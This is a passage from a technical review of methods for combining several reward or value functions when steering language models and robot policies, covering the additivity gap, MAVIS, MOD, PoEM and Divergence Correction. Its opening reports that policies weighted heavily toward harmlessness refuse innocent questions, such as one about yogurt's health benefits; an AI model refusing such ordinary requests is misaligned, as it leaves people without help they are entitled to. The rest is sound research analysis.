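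The error also depends on the choice of reward model. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, policies with a high weight on harmlessness refuse innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model used in training rewards these refusals, but a second harmlessness model penalises them. On such prompts, helpfulness would conflict with harmlessness under the first model but not under the second.

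The average scores of single-reward policies can be used to check the size of the gap without knowing the correlation. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) reports these scores for four base models. With Llama-3.1-8B, the policy trained for helpfulness scores 0.69 on helpfulness and −0.18 on harmlessness, and the one trained for harmlessness scores −0.80 and 0.43. The mean of r_1 − r_2 is therefore 0.87 under the first policy and −1.23 under the second, a difference of 2.10. If both policies are true optima for the same β and reference policy, the tangent limit implies that the average gap at the prompt is at most 0.53 for equal weights. If the curvature were constant, the gap would be 0.26. For the other three base models, the limit is between 0.52 and 0.57.

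The same distance implies that the range of r_1 − r_2 over completions averages at least 2.10. The sufficient condition for safe addition is that this range stays within 1.8β for every prompt, which here would require a β of about 1.2 or more. *Which Preferences to Train On?* uses a KL coefficient of 0.2 for its own helpfulness and harmlessness models. The reward scales may differ, but at that β the condition allows a range of at most 0.36. Adding soft values may still work outside this condition if the gaps of competing tokens are similar.

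## What happens in experiments when values are simply added?

Developers often use KL weights too small to meet the sufficient condition in the previous section, so only experiments can show whether adding values works at those weights. Most published experiments compare the rewards that different methods reach. But reward also depends on the quality of each value function and the strength of the steering, and either can hide the error caused by adding values.

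### Robot tasks with compatible goals

The pushing task of Haarnoja and colleagues is an early success for adding values. Their main algorithm, soft Q-learning, learns soft values, unlike DDPG and NAF, which produced the results given earlier. The table shows how far the cylinder ended from each of three targets placed one unit apart.

| Target | Trained on the target directly | Values added |
|---|---|---|
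| Bottom left | 0.11 ± 0.11 | 0.11 ± 0.05 |
| Bottom middle | 0.12 ± 0.09 | 0.09 ± 0.09 |
| Bottom right | 0.18 ± 0.17 | 0.15 ± 0.14 |

Adding the values did at least as well as direct training on every target, although the spreads are larger than the differences. The single-goal policies missed their horizontal or vertical goals by 0.07 to 0.13. Combining the horizontal and vertical misses by Pythagoras' theorem gives errors of about 0.15, 0.11 and 0.13, so the single-goal errors alone could roughly account for the results in the last column.

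In a second experiment, a Sawyer robot arm learned to stack Lego blocks and, separately, to avoid an obstacle. The stacking policy succeeded in all 20 trials without the obstacle. When the obstacle was added, the policy hit it in all ten trials and completed the stack in three. The avoidance policy never completed the stack. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all ten trials. Ten trials is a small sample, since a policy with a 75% success rate would still succeed in all ten about 6% of the time. The experiment also did not include a policy trained directly on both goals, so it shows that the sum is useful but not how close it is to the optimum.

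Both tasks suit addition because a single outcome can be best for both goals. The reward for horizontal position does not depend on vertical position, so the cylinder can be at the best horizontal and vertical positions at once. The arm can likewise take a path that avoids the obstacle and stacks the blocks. The avoidance reward also included moving towards the target block. When some outcome is best on every reward, the additivity gap vanishes as β approaches zero. Hunt and colleagues' "tricky" tasks have no such outcome, and adding values performed poorly on them.

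### Added values in a language model

Carleton and colleagues test adding values in text generation with their decoder, MAVIS. Each value model starts from TinyLlama, a small open language model, with an output layer that returns a single number. To collect training data, they sample several continuations of a prompt, branch each one at random points, and score the finished responses. The target for a partial response is the average score of the finished responses that branch from it. During decoding, each value model scores the 40 tokens that the reference policy considers most likely. For each token, MAVIS multiplies each model's score by the user's weight for that reward and adds the results.

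The paper derives the product rule for whole responses and proposes the token-level sum by analogy, without bounding the difference between them. Its only theorem shows that, for a single reward, repeated retraining improves the policy if the values are exact and the rewards are discounted. The proofs in the appendix cover only this theorem.

Even perfectly trained value models would not return the soft values V_i here. In later rounds, the training target subtracts a KL penalty, but with a smaller weight than the decoder uses. For helpfulness on the 7-billion-parameter model, the weight is 0.02 in the final round and 0.1 in the decoder, so the learned value includes only a fifth of the KL penalty that a soft value would.

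The experiments use three datasets:

- **Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues**, with rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour;
- **OpenAI's Summarize from Feedback**, with rewards for summary quality and faithfulness to the source;
- **PKU-SafeRLHF**, with a different pair of reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The reference policies are Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters for the first two datasets, and Alpaca 7B for the third. Each test uses 100 prompts with three responses per prompt.

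The main results are frontiers that plot the average score on one reward against that on another as the weights change. For the 7B model, the comparison includes a separate PPO run on the combined reward for each of several weightings. Carleton and colleagues report that MAVIS matches or exceeds the PPO frontier. It also exceeds the frontiers of Rewarded Soup and of multi-objective decoding (MOD), Shi and colleagues' token-by-token product.

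A separate test used the language model Qwen 2.5 72B as judge, with equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. The judge evaluated each pair of responses in both orders, giving 200 judgements per comparison. The table shows the share of judgements MAVIS won, with ties counted as not won.

| Competitor | How it obtains the mixture | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Alpaca 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | Multiplies the token probabilities of single-reward models | 56.5% | 59.5% | – |
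| Rewarded Soup | Averages the parameters of single-reward models | 67.5% | 62% | – |
| MOODPO | Trains one model on many weightings, stated in the prompt | 35.5% | 62% | – |
| PARM | Trains one scoring model on many weightings | – | – | 52% |

MOD and Rewarded Soup also combine separately trained parts, so MAVIS's wins over them do not show how much performance is lost by combining parts. Against MOODPO and PARM, which train directly on reward mixtures, MAVIS has a clear loss, a win and a near tie at 52%. With only 100 prompts, the standard error is up to 5 percentage points, so the 52% is compatible with no difference. Carleton and colleagues point out that the 7B MOODPO model matches the MAVIS frontier at only one point and responds poorly to changes in the weights. That is a good reason to prefer MAVIS when users choose their own weights, but MOODPO did better in the judge's comparison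 at equal weights.

The value models can also be merged after training. Carleton and colleagues trained a single network to reproduce the outputs of the three HH-RLHF value models. The merged network beat Rewarded Soup on combined reward for five of six three-way weightings. Merging saves computation, but because the network reproduces the separate values, it also reproduces any error in their sum.

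### What a match with PPO leaves open

The distance from the combined optimum splits into two parts. Write q for the decoder that adds values, and π_PPO for the policy that PPO finds on the combined reward:

J(π_w*) − J(q) = [J(π_w*) − J(π_PPO)] + [J(π_PPO) − J(q)]

If the two methods reach the same objective value, the second bracket is zero, but the first, PPO's own shortfall, is still unknown. Carleton and colleagues describe the PPO frontier as the best achievable with PPO, which may be well below the best achievable by any policy.

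The single-reward results suggest that this shortfall is real. When all the weight is on one reward, the sum has only one term and composition cannot cause an error. MAVIS already had the higher average reward in eight of ten such comparisons. These are the three for the 7B model on HH-RLHF:

| Reward | MAVIS reward | PPO reward | MAVIS KL divergence | PPO KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.31 | 2.10 | 18.64 | 17.81 |
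| Harmlessness | 2.66 | 2.46 | 4.65 | 4.23 |
| Humour | 2.38 | 2.36 | 3.78 | 10.43 |

MAVIS leads PPO by about 0.2 at the two ends of the frontier between helpfulness and harmlessness, so it could lose about that much to composition error in the middle and still match PPO there. MAVIS also leads PARM at the ends, with a 36% higher helpfulness reward and a 22% higher harmlessness reward.

The strength of the steering also changes along the frontier. For helpfulness and harmlessness on the 7B model, the KL weight is 0.10 with helpfulness alone and 0.14 with harmlessness alone, but 0.083 for most of the mixtures. Those mixtures are therefore steered more strongly than either single-reward policy, which can push the middle of the frontier outwards but also increase divergence. The KL figures reported for the PPO comparison cover only the single-reward policies, so they don't measure how far the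 mixtures diverged.

The choice of when to stop training also favours MAVIS. Carleton and colleagues added training rounds until its average reward on the test prompts exceeded that of the baselines at a similar or lower divergence. They therefore used the same prompts to help choose the value models and to measure success.

### A value model for the combined reward

The missing control is a value model trained on the combined reward, with the same starting network, prompts, training procedure and amount of data as the separate value models. A developer could decode with this model and with the sum of the separate values at the same KL weight, then compare average reward minus the KL penalty. Using this model as the baseline instead of PPO would remove the difference in training method.

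The first round would give a baseline. Its targets are expected values, which add, so any difference between the combined value model and the sum of the separate models is training error. In later rounds, each model would learn from text that it had steered itself. If the difference grew well beyond its first-round size, that would suggest that adding the values causes some of the error.

This control would not take much compute for a few weightings. For the first round, the developer can relabel the existing responses with the combined reward, so only later rounds need new text. For the 13B summarisation experiment, Carleton and colleagues used about 19.3 GPU-hours to collect data and train both value models, so one more model would perhaps take half that.

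Haarnoja and colleagues came close to running this control in 2018. They used the data collected for the single-goal policies to train a value function on the combined pushing task, but it did not converge in a reasonable time. Extracting a policy from the added values took almost no time by comparison. This is a practical reason to add values, but the size of the composition error remains unknown because they had no usable value function for the combined task to compare with the sum.

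### PPO on both sides

Methods that combine whole policies allow a comparison closer to this control. As shown in the section on soft values, multiplying single-reward optima token by token is the same as adding their soft values. Shi and colleagues use PPO with the same settings to train both the single-reward models that MOD combines and the models for the combined reward.

They get from whole responses to tokens in two steps. The first step replaces sampling with a search for the response that is most probable under the reference policy among those whose combined reward exceeds a threshold. They prove that, for a suitable threshold, the response with the highest weighted product of single-reward probabilities solves this problem. The rescaling constant is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen.

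The second step replaces the search over responses with greedy search, which picks the token that looks best at each position and never revises it. The three-token example shows how this can fail. The product is 0.41 for the best response, C followed by its good ending, but only 0.055 for A followed by either ending. Greedy search may still choose A, because A and C tie at the first token. Shi and colleagues list worse performance from token-level decoding as one limitation of their method.

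In the experiments with Llama-2 7B, MOD's frontier for summary quality and faithfulness generally lay above that of PPO trained on the combined reward, but its frontier for harmlessness and humour lay below PPO's. With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than Rewarded Soup's.

No decoder can score higher on the combined objective than the exact optimum. Where MOD beat PPO trained on the combined reward, either PPO fell short of that optimum or the two methods moved different distances from the reference policy. The data are not enough to tell which, because MOD's greedy search produces one response instead of a distribution, so Shi and colleagues could not measure its KL divergence and plotted only rewards. MOD's loss on harmlessness and humour is also hard to interpret, because imperfect single-reward models could cause it even if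 combining them introduced no error.

In another test, Shi and colleagues combined a 7B model trained for coding with two 13B models, one trained for safety and one for general quality. With nearly equal weights, the product scored 22.0 on coding, lower than any of the three models alone (41.7, 26.2 and 27.4). Putting 0.75 of the weight on the coding model raised the score to 45.1, above all three. These models do not share a reference policy, so the product rule does not apply to them even for whole responses, and the low score is not evidence about the additivity gap.

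### PoEM: comparing a product with reinforcement learning

Hamidieh and colleagues designed PoEM to predict what reinforcement learning on a new reward would produce, using policies already trained on other rewards. For each trained policy π_k, they compute the log-ratio

φ_k(x,y) = log π_k(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

and add the log-ratios with the weights that define the new reward. This is the product rule in logarithms, and their decoder applies it token by token.

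Most of the language experiments start from Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. For each combined reward, Hamidieh and colleagues also train a policy directly on that reward, using the same method as for the single-reward policies. They repeat some of these runs with another random seed to see how much the results of reinforcement learning vary when only the seed changes.

The single-reward policies come from three training methods. PPO uses learned reward models. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt, uses 20 computed text statistics, such as vocabulary diversity, formality and readability. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse responses, uses the same 20 statistics. The last column of the table gives the KL divergence between the directly trained policy and PoEM, divided by the directly trained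 policy's divergence from the reference policy. A value of 0 means a perfect match, and 1 means PoEM is no closer to the directly trained policy than the unsteered reference policy is.

| Single-reward policies | Combined rewards | PoEM closer than the reference policy | Median relative divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text statistics, GRPO | 32 | 32 | 0.24 |
| Text statistics, DPO | 32 | 13 | 1.05 |
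| Four general reward models, PPO | 8 | 8 | 0.29 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, PPO | 3 | 3 | 0.58 |

With the PPO policies, PoEM achieved 0.78 to 1.08 times the reward gain from direct training. For the text statistics, it achieved 0.83 to 1.00 times the gain after adjusting the steering strength. On nine combined rewards for the GRPO policies, PoEM and a second reinforcement-learning run had the same median error in reward, though the second run had a smaller error on six.

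The DPO row again shows that reward alone is a weak test. PoEM recovered most of the reward gain in that row, but its distribution was further from the directly trained policy's than the unsteered model's was on most of the combined rewards.

PoEM also reproduces trade-offs between rewards. On mathematics problems, Hamidieh and colleagues combined a policy trained for correct answers with one trained for short answers. PoEM's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of direct training and its average length within 15 tokens, while the better single policy could be off by 10 points or 88 tokens. PoEM matched direct training less closely when the weights summed to well over 1. In a task that involved calling software tools, a large extra weight on short reasoning made PoEM's reasoning shorter than the directly trained policy's.

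### Training error and composition error

The distance between PoEM and a directly trained policy combines several errors. The single-reward policies may not be optimal, direct training may not reach its optimum, and the two may differ in strength.

The adjustment to the steering strength deals with the last of these. GRPO divides each reward by its standard deviation across responses to a prompt, and DPO uses only which response in a pair was better. Both discard the scale of the reward, so a policy trained on a mixture moves about as far from the reference policy as one trained on a single reward. Averaging weakly related log-ratios gives a smaller shift because they partly cancel. With k unrelated log-ratios of equal size and equal weights, the average is smaller than each one by a factor of √k. Hamidieh and colleagues scale it back up by a factor calculated from the single-reward policies.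 This mismatch would exist even for one-token responses, so it is separate from the additivity gap.

Imperfect single-reward policies are a second source of error. However it was trained, each policy π_k is exactly optimal for its own implicit reward, βφ_k, so the whole-response product is exactly optimal for the weighted sum of these implicit rewards. Hamidieh and colleagues prove that if this sum differs from the intended combined reward by at most ε on every response, apart from a constant for each prompt, the whole-response product loses at most 2ε. They also prove that its divergence from the intended optimum is at most ε²/(2β²), which limits the loss to ε²/(2β). This second limit on the loss is tighter when ε is below 4β.

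Neither bound covers the token-by-token decoder. But implicit rewards also let the decoder's error be measured separately, because they make the whole-response product the exact target and leave no training error in the comparison.

### A direct measurement of the token-level gap

For this measurement, Hamidieh and colleagues reverse the formula for q from the section on soft values. They sample responses from the token-level decoder and weight each one by the product of its overlaps B(s), divided by Z, the average of that product over responses from q. The weighted sample then represents the whole-response product.

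The experiment covered three combinations of text statistics, with 16 prompts and 64 responses of up to 96 tokens per prompt. A strength of 1 is the plain weighted sum, and higher strengths include the adjustment described above. The last two columns give the relative divergence from the directly trained policy.

| Rewards combined | Strength | KL divergence of decoder from whole-response product | Change in combined reward | Token by token | Whole response |
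|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.62 | +0.02 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.65 | −0.02 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.48 | +0.02 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.59 | −0.03 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 2.72 | −0.03 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The two distributions differ measurably, and the difference grows with the number of rewards and the strength of steering. The decoder's exact loss on the implicit combined reward is the divergence times β, which comes to 0.62β per response for two rewards at a steering strength of 1. But switching to the whole-response product changes the intended combined reward by at most 0.03 standard deviations, so a developer who looked only at reward would not notice the difference between the distributions.

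The whole-response product is also further from the directly trained policy in all six cases, significantly so in five. Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that rescaling at each token is not what limits PoEM with these policies. However, distance from a trained policy is an imperfect standard, because the trained policy need not be optimal itself. The whole-response product looks worse by this measure even though it is, by construction, the better solution for the implicit rewards.

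The larger divergences are rough estimates. For eight rewards at the higher strength, a few responses carry most of the weight, so the 64 samples have an effective sample size of only about seven. The calculation also uses the logarithm of Z, and small-sample estimates of it tend to be too low, so the true divergence is probably larger than 2.72.

The choice of rewards may matter more. Many of the text statistics are rates, such as the share of words that are nouns, and a response can move towards a compromise a little with every word. When disagreement is spread evenly along all responses, their products of overlaps are similar, and equal gaps cancel. Helpfulness and harmlessness, however, can conflict over a single early choice, such as whether to refuse. PoEM's relative divergence was twice as high for that pair as for the four general reward models, which largely agree with one another.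 That figure includes training error, though, and covers only three mixtures. Hamidieh and colleagues have the two policies needed to repeat the overlap measurement on this pair, but their responses can run to 512 tokens, so the weights would probably be more uneven and the measurement would need many more samples.

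## Can the missing term be learned?

In the three-token example, the separate soft values are the same at A as at C, but one token later they favour opposite endings after A and the same ending after C. The additivity gap can therefore be calculated from the separate value functions if their values at later prefixes are also used. Hunt and colleagues train a network to estimate this gap and call the method Divergence Correction. Other methods learn the combined soft value directly from the reward scores.

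### Divergence Correction

The corrected decoder scores each candidate token by w V_1(sa) + (1−w) V_2(sa) − Δ(sa), which equals V_w(sa) if every term is exact. To find Δ, Hunt and colleagues repeatedly apply the gap recursion from the section on soft values. They start with Δ = 0 at every prefix, recompute each gap from the gaps one token later, and repeat. The first pass accounts only for disagreement over the next token, and each later pass extends this one token further. In the three-token example at β = 0.25, the first pass gives 0.331 at A and zero at the prompt, where the two optima agree. The second pass gives 0.091 at the prompt. Further passes change nothing, so the gaps have reached a fixed point, which is the exact correction.

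A language model has too many prefixes for this calculation, so a network C(s, w) has to approximate it. In the present notation, the training target is

target(s, w) = −β log Σ_a π_1*(a|s)^w π_2*(a|s)^(1−w) exp(−C′(sa, w)/β)

where C′ is an older copy of the network, held fixed for a while so that the target does not shift at every update. The loss is half the squared difference between C(s, w) and the target. (The printed loss lacks a logarithm before the second policy, but the theorem includes it.) The target contains no rewards, only the two policies and the network's own later estimates.

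The network needs the weight w as an input because the gap depends on w. The gap is zero when either reward has all the weight and positive in between if the optima differ. Hunt and colleagues draw a new w at random for each update. The weight affects only the target, so the same stored experience can train the network for every value of w.

Actions in Hunt and colleagues' robot tasks are continuous, so they estimate the sum over actions by sampling. A vocabulary is finite, but computing the target still requires an estimate of the correction after every candidate token. A network that scores one continuation at a time would have to run once per token. One that scores the whole vocabulary at once would be faster but perhaps less accurate. Zhou and colleagues compared the two designs for ordinary value functions. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, the faster design solved 81.4%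 of validation problems and the slower one solved 82.3%.

Divergence Correction removes the composition error but does not correct training error in V_1 and V_2. Even when imperfect, each value function defines a token-by-token policy, and an exact correction built from the two policies gives their whole-response product. As with PoEM, that product is optimal for the policies' implicit rewards, which may differ from the intended ones.

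### A shortcut for other weights, and the difficulty with more rewards

Hunt and colleagues also test a cheaper version, which learns the correction only at w = 1/2 and multiplies it by 4w(1−w) for other weights. The factor comes from Gaussian policies. If two policies have means μ_1 and μ_2 and the same variance σ², then

(1−w) D_w = w(1−w)(μ_1 − μ_2)²/(2σ²)

and dividing by the same expression at w = 1/2 gives 4w(1−w). The derivation also assumes that the correction is the same for every action. A correction with that property would cancel when the decoder rescales its probabilities, so the argument can only motivate the shortcut, and Hunt and colleagues concede that the assumptions are unjustified.

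The variance formula for the gap supports the shortcut better because it makes Δ proportional to w(1−w) without assuming Gaussian policies. The w(1−w) factor is therefore right whenever the formula is accurate, and it can also work when the formula is not. In the three-response example at β = 0.25 and w = 0.8, the shortcut gives 0.114 and the true gap is 0.112. After token A in the three-token example, the shortcut gives 0.212 instead of 0.183. As β approaches zero, it gives 0.32 at A, where the true gap is 0.20, so it can subtract far too much when steering is strong.

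The correction is harder to learn with more than two rewards. In steps of 0.1, there are 11 ways to divide the weight between two rewards, 66 for three and 1,001 for five, and the network has to be accurate for all of them. Hunt and colleagues extend their theorem to any number of rewards but warn that estimation may be harder. Their experiments combine only two rewards at a time.

The variance formula suggests a way round this. To second order, the gap is a sum over pairs of rewards, so

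Δ(s) ≈ Σ_{i<j} 4 w_i w_j Δ_ij(s)

where Δ_ij is the gap for rewards i and j with equal weights. A developer would learn one correction per pair, without weights as an input. This would take three corrections for three rewards and 45 for ten. The approximation inherits the shortcut's weakness under strong steering.

### Tests on control tasks

Hunt and colleagues compare four methods: adding the soft values, generalised policy improvement (GPI), a conditional Q-function, and Divergence Correction. GPI evaluates each single-reward policy on the combined reward and scores an action by the value of the policy that would do best after it. Each of these values is achievable, so GPI never overestimates V_w, and its policy does at least as well as every policy it draws on. The conditional Q-function learns the value of the combined reward directly, with the weight as an input.

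The simplest tests use an 8 × 8 grid in which the agent moves diagonally. In the "left-right" task the rewards lie on opposite sides, and in the "left-up" task the agent can collect both. The "tricky" task has separate rewards of 1 in one corner and a shared reward of 0.75 in the opposite corner. The continuous tasks repeat this choice between separate and shared rewards, using the three reward regions from the earlier point-mass example, where the compromise region, worth (0.75, 0.75), is best at equal weights.

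| Task | Addition | GPI | Conditional Q-function | Divergence Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, left-right | Fails to commit to a side | Good | – | Good |
| Grid, left-up | Good | Often misses one reward | – | Good |
| Grid, tricky | Poor | Poor | – | Optimal |
| Point mass, tricky | Poor | Misses the compromise | Reaches the compromise | Reaches the compromise |
| Manipulator, tricky | Mostly one-sided targets | Mostly one-sided targets | Reaches towards the compromise | Best returns |
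| Jumping ball, tricky | Poor | Largely succeeds | Largely succeeds | Largely succeeds |
| Ant, tricky | Poor | Reaches the compromise | Misses the compromise | Reaches the compromise |
| Ant, no compromise available | Stops between the goals | Good | Slightly worse | Good |

The manipulator is a jointed arm with five controlled degrees of freedom, and the ant is a simulated four-legged body with eight. Divergence Correction was the only method that did well on every task. On the point mass, the learned correction is large for moves down and to the left, which both single-reward policies prefer, and subtracting it makes the upward route to the compromise look best. The shortcut did almost as well as the full correction on every task except the point mass, where it also did well once Hunt and colleagues kept its value from falling below GPI's.

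For language models, the expected value U_w would be a cheaper floor. It is also never above V_w, and it adds across rewards.

The test conditions favoured the correction. For the manipulator and the jumping ball, Hunt and colleagues also trained policies to reach the compromise region and used them to collect experience, so the correction network saw states that the two single-reward policies might rarely have visited. A developer steering a language model would similarly need training text that includes compromises, which two specialised policies may seldom write.

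The continuous tasks also discount later rewards by factors between 0.9 and 0.99 per step, so roughly the next 10 to 100 steps matter. A response can be several hundred tokens long, with no discount. Because each target relies on the network's estimate one token later, errors can propagate through more steps.

### The correction is itself a soft value

Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2023), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove an exact relation between the soft values for any two rewards. For text it takes the form

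V_new(s) = V_old(s) + β log E_{π_old*}[exp((r_new − r_old)/β) | s]

The added term is again a soft value. Its reward is the difference between the two rewards, and its reference policy is the old optimum. The general theorem allows actions with random results, but for text the proof takes one step. Write exp(r_new/β) as exp(r_old/β) × exp((r_new − r_old)/β) and average over reference completions. The old optimum gives a completion its reference probability times exp((r_old − V_old(s))/β), so the average equals exp(V_old(s)/β) times an average over the old optimum's completions. Taking logarithms gives the result. (Adamczyk and colleagues write β for what is 1/β here.)

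Suppose a developer already has a policy that is optimal for helpfulness. The formula gives the combined value as

V_w(s) = V_1(s) + β log E_{π_1*}[exp((1−w)(r_2 − r_1)/β) | s]

After A, with equal weights and β = 0.25, the added term is −0.331, which lowers V_1 = 0.831 to the correct 0.5. But half of the average comes from the harmless ending, which the helpfulness policy writes only 1.8% of the time. A small sample would often not include that ending, and the combined value would then be far too low.

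A second theorem by Adamczyk and colleagues starts from the weighted sum. In this case the reference policy of the new problem is q, the decoder that adds soft values. Working through their formula for text, the reward at each remaining prefix comes out as −d, where d(s) = −β log B(s) is the cost of disagreement over the next token:

−Δ(s) = β log E_q[exp(−(total of d over s and later prefixes)/β) | s]

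Any method that learns soft values can therefore learn the correction. One could sample responses from q, multiply the overlaps B from a prefix to the end of each response, and train a network to predict the product. Minimising squared error pulls the prediction towards the mean, which is exp(−Δ(s)/β). At the prompt in the three-token example, the product is 0.266 for the 41.7% of responses that go through A and 1 for the rest. The mean is 0.694, so the gap is −0.25 × log 0.694 = 0.091.

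This avoids targets that depend on the network's own predictions, but the decoder q changes with the weights, so each setting of the weights needs new text or a reweighting of the old text. The products also become very small and uneven for long responses, as they did when Hamidieh and colleagues measured the gap.

Adamczyk and colleagues prove the theorem for any bounded function of the rewards, including the smaller of two rewards, which would suit a user who wants to protect whichever goal is doing worse. They tested that function in a small maze with two goals, using 25 random initialisations, and report that starting from known solutions speeds up learning. They did not test continuous tasks or language models.

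### Learning which scores occur together

A developer can also learn V_w without any single-reward optimum. For one reward, Zhou and colleagues use a network to predict the distribution of final scores that follows a prefix, then compute the soft value from that distribution. If the reward can take values other than 0 and 1, they divide the range of scores into bins, and the network predicts the probability of each bin.

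To collect data, the current steered decoder generates text up to a random point and the reference policy completes the response. Steering the prefixes trains the network on the kind it will receive during decoding, while the target remains the reference policy's distribution in every round. Carleton and colleagues' targets, by contrast, change as each value model steers its own text.

Each design choice helped in validation tests on GSM8K with an 8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was 81.4% with squared-error regression and 82.3% with predicting the distribution, and a second round of data raised it to 83.5%. On the GSM8K test set, accuracy was 69.1% for the unsteered model, 77.8% when steering with expected values, and 78.4% with soft values. The two steering methods differed more in KL divergence, which was 6.39 with expected values and 2.65 with soft values.

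For several rewards, the network would predict their joint distribution, meaning the probability of every combination of scores. With two rewards,

V_w(s) = β log Σ_{r_1, r_2} P(r_1, r_2 | s) exp((w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2)/β)

One network would give the combined soft value for any weights and any β, including weights that do not sum to 1. It would also distinguish A from C, because it would capture that high scores on the two rewards occur together after C but never after A. In the attribute example, it would supply p_12, the share of completions with both attributes.

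The training data would be the same reference completions, with every reward model scoring every response. With 20 bins per reward, a network that outputs the full joint distribution needs 400 cells for two rewards and 3.2 million for five. A network could instead predict one score at a time, using P(r_1, r_2 | s) = P(r_1 | s) P(r_2 | s, r_1). This needs only 20 outputs per reward, and adding a reward would require only one new predictor, which takes the earlier scores as inputs. For many rewards, the decoder would have to estimate the sum over score combinations by sampling.

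### Rare endings

Carleton and colleagues object to learning reward distributions from the reference policy because the high-scoring tail can be hard to learn without massive amounts of data, particularly when rewards have no fixed range. The guarantee that Zhou and colleagues prove also depends on this tail. It weakens as exp(r/β) varies more relative to its mean, and it contains a term that grows with exp((r_max − V)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. When the reward is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, this term can approach 1/p.

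In the earlier example, where one completion in a thousand scores 1 and β = 0.1, the standard deviation of exp(r/β) is about 30 times its mean. Estimating the mean at one prefix to within about 20% takes some 23,000 independent completions and gives the soft value to within about 0.02. A network needs fewer completions per prefix because it can learn from similar prefixes, but its training data must still include some successes.

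With several rewards, the important endings can be rarer still. If 10% of completions do well on each of two rewards and the rewards are independent, only 1% do well on both. Letting the steered decoder write the beginning helps with prefixes near a good ending, but it helps less with early prefixes because the reference policy must still write the rest of the response. The developer could let a steered policy finish some responses and weight each one by its reference probability divided by its steered probability. This keeps the average correct, but a few large weights may dominate it.

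Researchers in general reinforcement learning have developed methods for learning the joint distribution of several rewards. *Distributional Multivariate Policy Evaluation and Exploration with the Bellman GAN* (2018) proposes a generative network that learns this distribution under a fixed policy. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) trains a deep network on the joint distribution to capture the correlation between sources of reward. *Foundations of Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that using more than one reward creates new computational and statistical problems, and proposes algorithms to handle them.

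Much of the difficulty in these methods comes from passing distributions backwards from one step to the next. A language model's rewards arrive only at the end, so ordinary supervised learning on finished responses would be enough. One algorithm in the 2024 paper would need care here because it represents distributions by weights that may be negative. An average of exp(r_w/β) under such weights can be negative, which leaves the soft value undefined.

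### Means and covariances

A smaller network could learn only the means and covariances of the rewards. Cutting off the expansion of the soft value after its second term gives

V_w(s) ≈ U_w(s) + Var(r_w | s)/(2β)

The variance of the combined reward follows from the separate variances and the covariances:

Var(r_w | s) = Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j Cov(r_i, r_j | s)

A network can learn all of these by regression on reference completions, with r_i and the products r_i r_j as targets. Two rewards require five outputs, three require nine, and ten require 65. None of the outputs depends on the weights or β, so the decoder can combine them for any choice of either. Subtracting the square of a learned mean from a learned mean square can give a negative variance. A developer can prevent this by having the network output a matrix and multiplying it by its own transpose to get the covariances.

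In the three-token example at β = 0.25, the combined reward does not vary after A or B, so their values stay at the correct 0.5 and 0.6. After C its variance is 0.25, so the estimated value is 0.5 + 0.25/0.5 = 1. The probabilities of A, B and C become 0.101, 0.151 and 0.748, compared with the optimal 0.160, 0.239 and 0.602. The loss falls to 0.012, about a quarter of the loss from either sum. In the earlier proof example, the same formula raises the value of the full proof from 0.20 to 0.52, just above that of the partial answer. Its probability rises from 0.23 to 0.52, compared with the optimal 0.61.

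The formula's value of 1 at C is too high, since V_w there is 0.831, and the error grows as steering gets stronger. At β = 0.1 the formula gives C a value of 1.75, although no response scores more than 1. When successes are rare, the formula's value is too low. If one completion in a thousand scores 1 and β = 0.1, it gives 0.006 instead of 0.31.

If separate soft values are also available, the decoder can cap the estimate at their weighted sum, which V_w never exceeds when the weights sum to 1. In the three-token example, the cap lowers the estimate at C to 0.831 and makes every value exact, because the weighted sum is wrong only at A and the variance formula is wrong only at C. Other examples may not work out exactly, but the cap never makes an overestimate worse.

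### Scaling each reward before learning its value

The decoder can remove the scaling part of the gap without any joint information by adding the S_i, the soft values of the weighted rewards w_i r_i. Only the dependence part then remains.

Training a value function on w_i r_i would fix the weight in advance. A network of the kind Zhou and colleagues use avoids this, because

S_i(s) = w_i × (soft value of r_i at a KL weight of β/w_i)

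and one predicted distribution gives the soft value at every KL weight. With a weight of one half and β = 0.25, the decoder would compute the soft value at 0.5 and halve it. A developer who already has such networks could make this change without further training.

The fix is exact if the rewards are independent among the completions of each prefix. When the rewards conflict, it removes only part of the error, and when they are positively correlated, it can increase the error. For the identical rewards in the earlier table, where the plain sum is exact, the fix would introduce an error of −0.075.

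The next table applies these methods to the first token of the three-token example.

| Values used | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of soft values | 0.417 | 0.165 | 0.417 | 0.047 |
| Soft values of scaled rewards | 0.381 | 0.239 | 0.381 | 0.039 |
| Means and covariances | 0.101 | 0.151 | 0.748 | 0.012 |
| GPI | 0.094 | 0.257 | 0.649 | 0.005 |
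| Exact correction or joint distribution | 0.160 | 0.239 | 0.602 | 0 |

Scaling the rewards gives B its correct probability but leaves A and C tied, because it still uses each reward separately. GPI does well because, after C, each single-reward policy favours the ending best for the combined reward. It would do worse if the good compromise needed several more tokens that neither policy tends to write, as in the tricky grid.

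### Models that take the weights as an input

A network that takes the user's weights as input along with the prefix can learn V_w(s) directly, without adding separate values. For each reference completion, the developer draws random weights, computes the combined reward, and trains the network to predict exp(r_w/β). With enough data and capacity, this method has no composition error. It needs the same fully scored responses as learning the joint distribution and has the same problem with rare endings.

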